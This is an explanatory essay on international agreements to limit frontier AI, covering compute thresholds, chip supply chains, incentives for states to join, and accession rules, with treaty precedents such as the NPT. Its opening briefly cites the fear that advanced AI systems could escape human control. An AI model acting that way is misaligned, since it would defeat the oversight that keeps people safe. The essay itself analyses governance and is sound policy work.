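# How states outside an international agreement on frontier AI could be brought in

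## What it means to join an agreement on frontier AI, and why outsiders matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Some researchers and politicians want governments to agree on limits to that work. They fear that systems far more capable than today's could escape human control, help people build weapons, or tempt a state to strike before a rival's AI makes its defences useless. An agreement on such limits would probably be plurilateral, meaning that it would start among a few states and let others join later. States bound by the agreement are members ("parties" in legal terms), and all others are non-members. Non-members matter because the danger crosses borders. A system that escapes control in a non-member state threatens members just as much.

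As of early December 2026, no binding agreement among states limits frontier AI. The United States and China, where most frontier development happens, agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step comes with enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope for now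 of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell frontier models in its 27 states, but it is the EU's internal law and does not limit what they may train.

Three looser or narrower groupings already exist. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories but does not appear to bind them as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, and 29 countries agreed to found it in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

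The proposals go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt, potentially for decades, work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition of that kind until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe. Trager proposes a milder step that he thinks is achievable soon, which is to create an international body that sets standards for AI, modelled on those that govern global finance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*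 (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey that counted 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

### Measuring what an agreement would limit

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model. Their draft therefore limits compute, which inspectors can count. Compute here means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it.

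The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. MIRI's draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute at which the ban would start. The ban would also have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models would stay in use.

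Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion, so a chip with twice that figure counts as two H100s.

The draft treaty uses this unit for its second limit, which would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The two limits match fairly well, because sixteen H100s would need almost exactly a year to perform 10²⁴ operations at their rated speed, and two years at a more realistic half speed. By contrast, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million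 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In theory, that fleet could repeat the Grok 4 run in under four days at half speed if used for nothing else.

### Signing, ratifying and acceding

Signing a treaty is usually not enough to join it. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that, where a treaty requires ratification, a signature shows only that the state is willing to continue the process. The signatory must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it consents to be bound only when it ratifies. The time between signature and ratification allows the government to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs.

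A state that never signed the treaty can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Accession is available only if the treaty provides for it or if all the parties later agree to allow it. This matters for an agreement meant to grow, because without an accession clause any one member can keep a latecomer out by withholding its consent. A state may also stay outside the agreement and declare that it will follow the rules. Such a state is called an adherent and has no vote.

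The Council of Europe convention shows that many states can sign an agreement without becoming bound by it. It opened for signature in September 2024. By October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified, so the convention was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications before it binds anyone, at least three of them from the Council's own member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*.

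### How outsiders can undo members' restraint

If a stricter treaty came into force among some states, the obvious way for a non-member to defeat it would be to build what the members had agreed not to build. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses from people arguing for a worldwide halt, but even if the true delays were several times longer, they would fall short of the decades envisaged in the draft.

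Building frontier AI takes a large AI industry. The five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks, all American, had a total of about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and few states could assemble even a small part of that. A state that could would have a second kind of influence, because it could set off a race. MIRI warns that if members learn of such a state's project and doubt that they can stop it, they may drop the agreement and resume their own projects.

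An outside state also needs an AI industry to undercut the members' companies, though one somewhat behind the frontier might be enough. A company that doesn't pay for inspections or safety work can charge less than a regulated competitor, which gives the competitor a reason to lobby its government against joining. The outside company has a reason to do the same, because it would keep the profits of a risky project while the whole world bore the risk. MIRI expects this reluctance to spread from company to company.

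The remaining routes are open to much smaller states. A country needs little more than a permissive law and a building to host research that a member has banned. It doesn't need to own any chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A laboratory in a non-member state could do the same unless members check who their cloud customers are. Hosting also damages the agreement from within, because each member has to wonder whether another is secretly running a forbidden project abroad.

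Researchers can move as well. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of them could change what an outside programme can do. Money and visas are enough to attract them, although without chips they could do only theory and small experiments.

Small experiments may be the larger worry in the long run. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes less effective over time. If, hypothetically, the compute needed for some dangerous capability halved every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁴ after seven years and would no longer be covered by the ban in MIRI's draft treaty. Research on algorithms needs talent and a modest number of chips, while developing better chips requires a semiconductor industry, which very few states have. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research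 to cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage. That is plausible for a state working alone, but less so if it can use ideas published elsewhere. The draft treaty restricts research on algorithms for this reason, but the restrictions bind only members and their people.

Members have to monitor even those non-members that have no AI ambitions. This burden is greatest at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work, and it falls hardest on small countries, which have the least intelligence capacity of their own.

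### Who controls the chips

Several of these routes become harder or impossible if the outsider cannot get AI chips. MIRI describes four steps in the chip supply chain where one company or a few dominate.

| Step | Who does it | Home of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | US companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes almost all of the processors, in a couple of plants | Taiwan |
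| Lithography | ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest circuits | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market | South Korea (the first two) and the United States |

The finished chips are nearly as concentrated as the means of making them. The world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. That leaves a little over four million for everybody else, including other American companies. China is trying to reproduce every step of the chip supply chain. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips,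 has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore cut off most of the world from new advanced chips if they acted together. They would use export controls, which are laws that require a licence to sell listed goods abroad or forbid the sale. But a state that is home to a supplier can be as dangerous outside the agreement as one that is home to a developer. The Netherlands has none of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, yet a Dutch government outside the agreement could allow ASML to equip a rival's factories.

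Controlling new chips also doesn't affect those already sold. MIRI points out that chips break down and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock should lose value over time. But this takes years, and the outsider can still train models on its existing chips in the meantime. MIRI's boldest claim, that no country outside the coalition could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, assumes that China is already a member.

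### When a state gains by joining

Why would a state that benefits from other countries' restraint accept limits of its own? A simple inequality sets out the choice. A state gains by joining if

A + P + R > C

A is the value of access that the agreement reserves for members. Economists call such a benefit a club good because members share it and can exclude others. MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. P is the value of the penalties that the state avoids by joining, such as import bans on its AI services. A refusal to sell chips could count under either A or P, but not both. R is the extra safety that the state gets from its own joining. C is the cost of complying. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, surrendering the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and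 imposing losses on industry and financial markets.

The test does not include the safety a state gains from other states' restraint. The state gets that safety whether or not it joins, which is the free-rider problem.

In an invented example, ten states have AI programmes of equal size. Each state that stops its programme makes each of the ten, itself included, safer by an amount worth 3, but loses something worth 10 by stopping.

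| Situation | Safety received | Cost paid | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten stop | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Nine stop: each of the nine | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| Nine stop: the one that continues | 27 | 0 | 27 |

Every state would rather have all ten stop than none, but each would also rather be the one that continues, because a state that stops gains 3 and loses 10 by doing so. This is true however many others have stopped, so if every government acts on it, nobody stops and each state ends with 0 instead of 20. Access (A) and penalties (P) can close the gap of 7. If A is 4 and P is 5, the left side of the test is 12, which is more than the 10 the state loses by stopping, so it joins.

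R can be larger than this. If three other states would leave the agreement unless one large state joined, that state's joining secures the restraint of four states. This is worth 12 to it, so it has reason to join without any inducement. R also changes if, as MIRI believes, a single reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the safety benefit then comes only when the last state stops. For that last state, R is 30, far above the cost. For the first state to stop, R is zero unless it can count on the other nine to stop too, so its problem is mainly trust rather than free-riding.

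These quantities are also partly matters of opinion. Trump has called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A government that thinks this way will put R close to zero and count every delayed model as part of C. Even large rewards and penalties might not persuade it to join.

A state with no frontier developers gains little safety from its own promise not to train large models, but it also gives up little by making that promise. Most of C is then its share of the cost of inspections and monitoring. MIRI proposes that wealthier members pay part of that share.

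## Deciding which states may join and who admits them

If a treaty has no accession clause, each member can veto latecomers unless the negotiating states agreed on accession outside the text. This default, one of the strictest admission rules there is, comes from Article 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how states make and keep treaties. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

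Drafters can loosen that rule as much as they like. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that a treaty may open accession to all other states or only to a limited, defined number of them. Existing agreements on AI and digital trade handle accession in four ways.

| Design | Who decides | Example | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | The joining state | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories in July 2026, 38 by November |
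| By invitation | The government that convenes the group | Pax Silica | 7 signatories in December 2025, about 25 by August 2026 |
| Unanimous consent | Every existing party | Council of Europe AI convention | One ratification in two years, and no accessions |
| Negotiated terms and a vote | The existing members, after talks with the applicant | Two Pacific trade agreements, the CPTPP and the DEPA | The United Kingdom joined one and South Korea the other in 2024 |

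### Open to all: the World AI Cooperation Organization

A fully open clause lets any state join without the members' approval. Under Article 35 of the UN Watercourses Convention, a treaty on shared rivers, for example, a state joins by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General. An open clause doesn't guarantee quick growth, though. The UN adopted the convention in 1997, and it took until 2014 to collect the 35 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

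The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, has grown much faster. Any state may join, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and the organization's Council may give observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental body. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica brought the total to 37. By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

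The term "founding member" overstates the status of signatories that have yet to ratify. China was the first to ratify. Its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, in a decision published by Beijing Daily. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. Acceptance has the same effect as ratification, and some states use it when their constitution does not require the head of state to ratify. China receives these notices because it is the depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who has joined.

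It is less clear when the organization legally comes into existence. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two. If the agreement does take effect then, the organization needed very few ratifications to start, because China became the first to ratify less than three weeks earlier.

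Countries have signed quickly partly because the agreement seems to require so little of them. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, none of which restrains anyone's AI development. In return, China has promised developing countries training, seminars, regional cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly packages activities China already runs with individual countries. She adds that little is known about how it will work or who will pay for it. In the participation test, the cost of complying (C) is close to zero, so even a small value of access (A)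 makes joining worthwhile.

Open admission would cause more trouble in an agreement that limited frontier AI, because new members usually get votes. WAICO's voting rules show how those votes could matter. The law professor Magliveras (2026) explains that two-thirds of all members must attend before the Council can decide anything. It decides by consensus, but if every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough. If all 38 signatories became members, a meeting would need 26 of them. If exactly 26 came and all voted, 18 could carry a decision, fewer than half of the membership.

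If ten states with large AI industries founded an agreement on these terms and twenty states without one joined, the newcomers would have two-thirds of the votes. They could tighten or loosen limits that place no burden on them, and the founders could lose control of the rules even if no founder had changed its mind. An open clause therefore removes the risk that one member blocks a rival, but creates a risk that newcomers outvote the states whose restraint the agreement exists to secure.

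### By invitation: Pax Silica

The United States formed its own grouping by choosing whom to invite. In December 2025 the State Department hosted eight governments in Washington. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration with the United States, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, however, counts those two among the countries that formed the group, and lists Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) as guests.

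India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, on the sidelines of an AI summit in New Delhi, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Membership grew most at a second Washington summit on 25 June, where the European Commission signed for the EU. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties that week, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten.

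The declaration had 25 signatories by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington think tank. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 26 participants (24 countries, the EU and Taiwan), and the legal briefing cited earlier gives 24 signatories. If the declaration were a treaty, the depositary's register would settle who had joined.

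Two other documents are easy to confuse with the Pax Silica Declaration. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity that commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, but signing it does not make a country a signatory of that declaration. On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the EU nor the Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed it.

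Under the original declaration, signatories promise to keep supplies for the AI industry stable, to cooperate on advanced technology, and to respond together to unfair practices such as dumping and overproduction. The San Francisco text goes somewhat further. In it, the ten governments agree on a definition of the technologies and infrastructure to protect, promise to cooperate in enforcing their existing rules, and resolve to set up working groups, of which the State Department has proposed five. The commitments in both texts are political, with no penalty for breaking them. Each government still applies its own rules, and neither text caps what a member's companies may build.

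Admitting members by invitation is quick. Pax Silica's membership more than tripled in eight months. The convening government can also keep the group to states it trusts, which matters if members are to share anything valuable. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes one planned benefit, Pax Pass, which would give partners' AI goods faster, pre-approved processing when they ship through Panama. The AI chip deals that some of these states have made with Washington are a bigger benefit. An inner group such as the San Francisco ten can also take on more than the other members without waiting for everyone to agree.

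When states join by invitation, outsiders do not know what would get them in. Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica's membership is inconsistent, leaving out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. A government cannot change its behaviour to meet an unwritten condition, so the prospect of an invitation gives it little reason to change. Selective invitations can also harden opposition. The San Francisco text does not name China, but its aims include keeping sensitive technology from "hostile actors". Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded that there should be no "exclusive groupings" in AI. Such opposition may be acceptable for a supply chain coalition directed partly at China, but it would hinder an agreement that needed China as a member from the start.

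### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is the only country on both The National's June list of Pax Silica members and SESEC's list of WAICO signatories. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the launch and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

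According to the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz, the government said it wanted access to a forum for sharing good practice and building its AI capabilities, and hoped to narrow its technological gap with other countries. The draft was open for public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing.

The simpler explanation for a state joining both groupings is that neither requires anything the other forbids, though the state may be playing two great powers against each other. It can promise reliable supply chains in Washington and technical cooperation in Shanghai and keep both promises. Dual membership therefore demands little of the state, and the other members can infer almost nothing from it about which side the state would take in a dispute.

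That would change if membership carried real restrictions. Suppose an agreement on frontier AI gave its members advanced chips on condition that they didn't pass them on, and one member had also agreed to pool computing power with a second group. The two promises would conflict. Drafters can prevent this by requiring applicants to disclose their other AI commitments and give up any that clash. Banning members from joining any other AI grouping would needlessly keep out states like Kazakhstan that want good relations with everyone.

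### Unanimous consent: the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states separate from the EU, has a much more careful procedure for its AI convention. Its members, the EU and eleven other states that took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Canada, may sign and ratify without an invitation. All other states need one under Article 31. The Council's Committee of Ministers issues it after consulting the parties and obtaining their unanimous consent. The committee's own approval requires two-thirds of the votes cast, a majority of all its members, and unanimity among the members whose states are parties.

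States that took part in negotiating the text have a lasting privilege. The United States took part and could join whenever it liked, even if a party objected, but China did not take part and could join only if every party agreed.

Nobody can use Article 31 yet, because it applies only after the convention enters into force, and so far only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Governments have kept signing, including Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Georgia, which signed on the opening day in September 2024, has since also signed the WAICO agreement.

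The legal duties that the convention imposes on states that ratify it are the likely cause of this delay. Unanimity didn't cause it, since none of the states that have signed needed anyone's consent to ratify. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, describes these duties as binding commitments that cover AI systems throughout their life, with trade-offs made to reach consensus. They don't limit the size of training runs, so governments asked to give up large AI projects would probably take even longer.

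The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has nearly the same accession clause, with its requirement of unanimous consent, and has grown to more than 70 parties on several continents. A veto evidently does little harm when members have no particular reason to keep an applicant out. But China and Russia have both stayed outside the convention, so its members have never had to decide whether to admit a major rival.

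The rule also gets harder to satisfy as an agreement grows. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to an applicant.

| Existing members | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 38 | 14% |

With a two-thirds rule and ten members, by contrast, four members would have to object to keep the applicant out, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. Real objections are not independent, because allies tend to object together. A determined rival is also almost certain to object, and under unanimity that alone leaves the applicant almost no chance.

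Founders choose a unanimity rule mostly because they fear letting in the wrong state more than they fear growing slowly. In data on about 300 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005, Blake and Payton found that smaller and security-related bodies were more likely to vote by unanimity, according to *lit review of some international organisations*. A new agreement on frontier AI would be small and concerned with security, so its founders may well choose unanimity by habit.

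### Negotiated terms and a vote: the CPTPP and the DEPA

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade agreement that eleven Pacific countries signed in 2018. It cuts tariffs and sets rules on matters such as state-owned companies and the flow of data across borders. Under Article 5, any state or separate customs territory may join on terms it agrees with the existing members.

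The members of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement, admit new states in two stages. They first decide whether to open talks with an applicant. If they do, a working group examines the applicant's laws and negotiates how far it will open its markets, and the members then have to approve the result. Under the Auckland Principles, which the members published in 2023, every decision requires consensus, and an applicant must be ready to meet the agreement's high standards and have a record of keeping its trade commitments.

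The United Kingdom applied in February 2021 and passed the first stage four months later. It signed in July 2023 and became a member in December 2024. The process took nearly four years even though the UK had a friendly government and its laws already met most of the requirements.

China applied to join the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, in September 2021, and Taiwan applied six days later. By the end of 2025 the members had opened talks with Costa Rica and Uruguay, which had both applied in 2022, but not with China or Taiwan. A consensus rule with no deadline lets members leave an application pending indefinitely, so none of them had to veto China's or Taiwan's in public.

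The two applications also affect each other, because each new member gains a say over later applicants. Whichever of China and Taiwan entered first could keep the other out permanently. Members that might accept either one have to consider what their decision would mean for the other, and the easiest way to avoid the choice is to do nothing.

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) has treated China differently so far. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed it in 2020 to set rules for digital trade, and it also allows others to join on agreed terms. South Korea applied in 2021 and joined in May 2024. China applied in November 2021, and the three members opened a working group for it in August 2022. Talks were continuing at the end of 2025.

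The DEPA and the CPTPP both let a single member block an application, yet China passed the first stage of joining the DEPA within ten months and was still outside the CPTPP after four years. Their content probably explains much of the difference. The DEPA's commitments are fairly soft. On AI, for example, members need only endeavour to promote frameworks for its responsible use. The CPTPP would require deep changes to how China runs its state-owned companies, and its members include Japan and Australia, which have had serious trade disputes with Beijing. This suggests that states would find it hard to join an agreement on frontier AI, which would resemble the CPTPP in the depth of its commitments and have sharper rivalries among its members.

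Still, negotiated accession is the only one of the four designs in which a newcomer accepts demanding obligations and the members check beforehand that it can meet them. The World Trade Organization admits members in much the same way. Outsiders can also learn from the negotiations what they would have to change. But accession takes time. Talks lasting four years would span several generations of AI models, and a state that expected to wait that long would have good reason to keep building in the meantime.

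### What the clause has to settle

A drafter can borrow from all four designs, and most of the choices depend on a few words in the text, such as "state". An agreement that relies on controlling chips needs Taiwan's cooperation, but most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so a clause open only to states would exclude it. The CPTPP's phrase "separate customs territory" solves this for trade. Pax Silica could include Taiwan informally because its declaration is not a treaty. China might refuse to join any agreement that admitted Taiwan on equal terms, so the agreement may need a separate arrangement that covers Taiwan's chip factories without making Taiwan a full member. The EU also needs its own wording. Under the Watercourses Convention, regional organizations can join and are to agree with their member states who is responsible for which obligations.

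The clause should also set when accession opens. The Council of Europe made outsiders wait until its convention was in force, but a treaty doesn't have to require this. The UN Secretary-General has accepted accessions to some conventions before they took effect. If an agreement on frontier AI allowed early accession, an outside state could help bring it into force by joining, which would give that state some extra influence and a reason to join quickly.

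The agreement also needs a voting rule for admitting new members. Requiring unanimity protects members' secrets but lets any member veto a rival's admission. A majority rule removes the veto, but a member forced to accept a hostile newcomer might leave. One compromise is to let a member that loses the vote withhold some cooperation from the newcomer, such as sharing technology, while the limits and inspections still apply to both states' AI programmes. The member would then have less reason to block the accession.

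The founders will be reluctant to admit states that could outvote them, so the agreement could give some members more votes than others. ITER, the international fusion energy project, does this and still has the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU as members. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* reports that the EU holds 45% of the votes, that no other member holds more than roughly 10%, and that many issues require unanimity. It also attributes the failure to bring the United States into the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, to the lack of weighted voting. Poorer states have often objected to weighted voting. They may object less if the agreement keeps equal votes but requires that any change to the technical limits also win the support of most members with frontier AI programmes.

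A deadline would keep members from blocking an application by leaving it unanswered. The clause could give members 90 days to answer, treat silence as consent, and require any member that refuses to explain in writing which condition the applicant failed to meet. Such a rule would have forced a decision on China's CPTPP application years ago. The decision might well have been a refusal, but China would at least have known the outcome and the reasons for it.

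Applicants need not all go through the same procedure. The agreement could automatically admit a state with no large AI projects once it accepts the standard terms. Any government that wants to watch first could become an observer. States above a set amount of computing power would negotiate their terms and face a vote. If the threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents, for example, most countries could join within months, and members could spend their time on the few applications that determine whether the agreement works. The drafters would have to count chips that a state's companies rent abroad as well as those on its territory. Otherwise, an applicant could stay below the threshold by moving its computing to a neighbouring country.

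## Setting the obligations of states that join later

A state that joins three years after the founders has spent those years without the limits they accepted from the start. The members can ask it to take on the same duties they have, or negotiate separate terms with each state that joins. Governments still outside will see what terms it gets and judge whether they would benefit from waiting.

Suppose membership brings a state benefits worth 12 a year (A, P and R in the participation test) and complying costs founders 10 a year. The state looks ten years ahead and values staying outside at zero.

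| Terms for a state that joins in year three | Yearly cost | Gain from joining at once | Gain from waiting three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the founders' | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Softer | 7 | 20 | 35 |
| Slightly harsher | 11 | 20 | 7 |
| Much harsher | 13 | 20 | 0, because it never joins |

If states that join later get the same terms as those that joined at the start, a state that waits loses only three years of membership. Giving later joiners a discount of about 9% is enough to make waiting the better choice. Harsher terms push states to join early, but a government that missed the start for an innocent reason, such as an election, may stay out for good.

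Identical duties also mean that members don't have to negotiate with every applicant. But the duties may change before a latecomer joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a limit meant to hold capabilities steady would have to drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²² in three years, so a state joining then would face a much tighter limit than the founders first did.

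Limits can also loosen over time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organization would specify when AI development can safely go further. A state that expected looser rules after that period might stay outside the agreement until it ended.

The terms a state can negotiate when it joins late depend on how much it and the members need each other. A state that develops its own AI while it waits can offer more and make stronger threats. Finke thinks that if a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, the members might be able to leave the agreement lawfully, because the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after some fundamental changes of circumstances. Members would concede a lot to avoid that. But a state that is becoming more dependent on the members will get worse terms the longer it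 waits.

### India and the cut-off date of 1 January 1967

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, and any state may join at any time. Members' duties depend on whether they count as nuclear-weapon states, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines as states that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, meaning international inspections and accounting, on all their nuclear material.

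Five states had tested a nuclear device by the cut-off: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The cut-off was eighteen months before the treaty opened, so no government could qualify by rushing a test. It also allowed France and China to enter as nuclear-weapon states even though they joined only in 1992.

India had not tested a nuclear device by the treaty's cutoff date. It was one of 21 states that abstained when the UN voted on the treaty in 1968, according to the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear plants under the treaty. India exploded a device in 1974. After that, it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, which meant ending its weapons work and opening every nuclear plant to inspectors. The parties have never amended the treaty, and moving the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of the members, including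 every nuclear-weapon state and every member with a seat on the IAEA's board.

The United States responded to India's 1974 nuclear test by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. It stopped its own nuclear exports to India a few years later and urged others to do the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India continued its nuclear program and tested weapons again in 1998. In July 2005, President George W. Bush promised to work for full civilian nuclear trade with India as part of a broader partnership. This trade required an exemption from the group's rule that a buyer must have safeguards on all its nuclear material.

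According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, six governments raised concerns in August 2008 that the deal would undermine the NPT, and almost half the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group proposed amendments, about 50 in all. The group still adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008).

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption, *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lists India's commitments. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under safeguards. It would adopt the suppliers' export rules, keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, suppliers could sell to the safeguarded plants. India kept its weapons, and its military plants stayed closed to inspectors.

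The text is vague about what would follow another test. It says only that the suppliers will meet and act under paragraph 16 of their guidelines if "circumstances have arisen which require consultations". Pacific Forum (2019) explains that paragraph 16 calls for a consensus decision on whether to end cooperation. One friendly supplier could therefore block a joint cut-off, though each government could still stop its own sales.

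The Embassy of India (2008) welcomed a "clean waiver". Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called it a "nonproliferation disaster", because the suppliers had exempted a hold-out from the comprehensive safeguards they demanded of others. India soon signed agreements with France and Russia, and the French company Areva supplied 300 tonnes of uranium. The American government had pushed the exemption through, but American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India by mid-2012. The Congressional Research Service reported that they worried about an Indian law that made reactor suppliers liable for accidents.

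India gained access to nuclear trade but not the status. In June 2026 it was still seeking membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. In October it again asked the UN for a "non-discriminatory" framework for disarmament, Times of Oman's *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN* (2026) reported.

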